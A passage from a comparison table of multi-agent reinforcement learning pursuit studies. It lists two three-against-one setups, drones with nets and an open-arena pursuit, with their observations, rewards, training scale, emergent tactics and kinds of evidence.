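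| Gavin and Bronz, drones with nets | All positions and velocities | Shared reward for a catch | Three against one, 5 billion steps per side | Staggered attempts | Selected examples; statistics on catches |
| Sharma and colleagues, pursuit | Positions in an open arena | Contact with the evader | Three against one, 5,000 test games | Circling that varies with the opponents | Controlled test |
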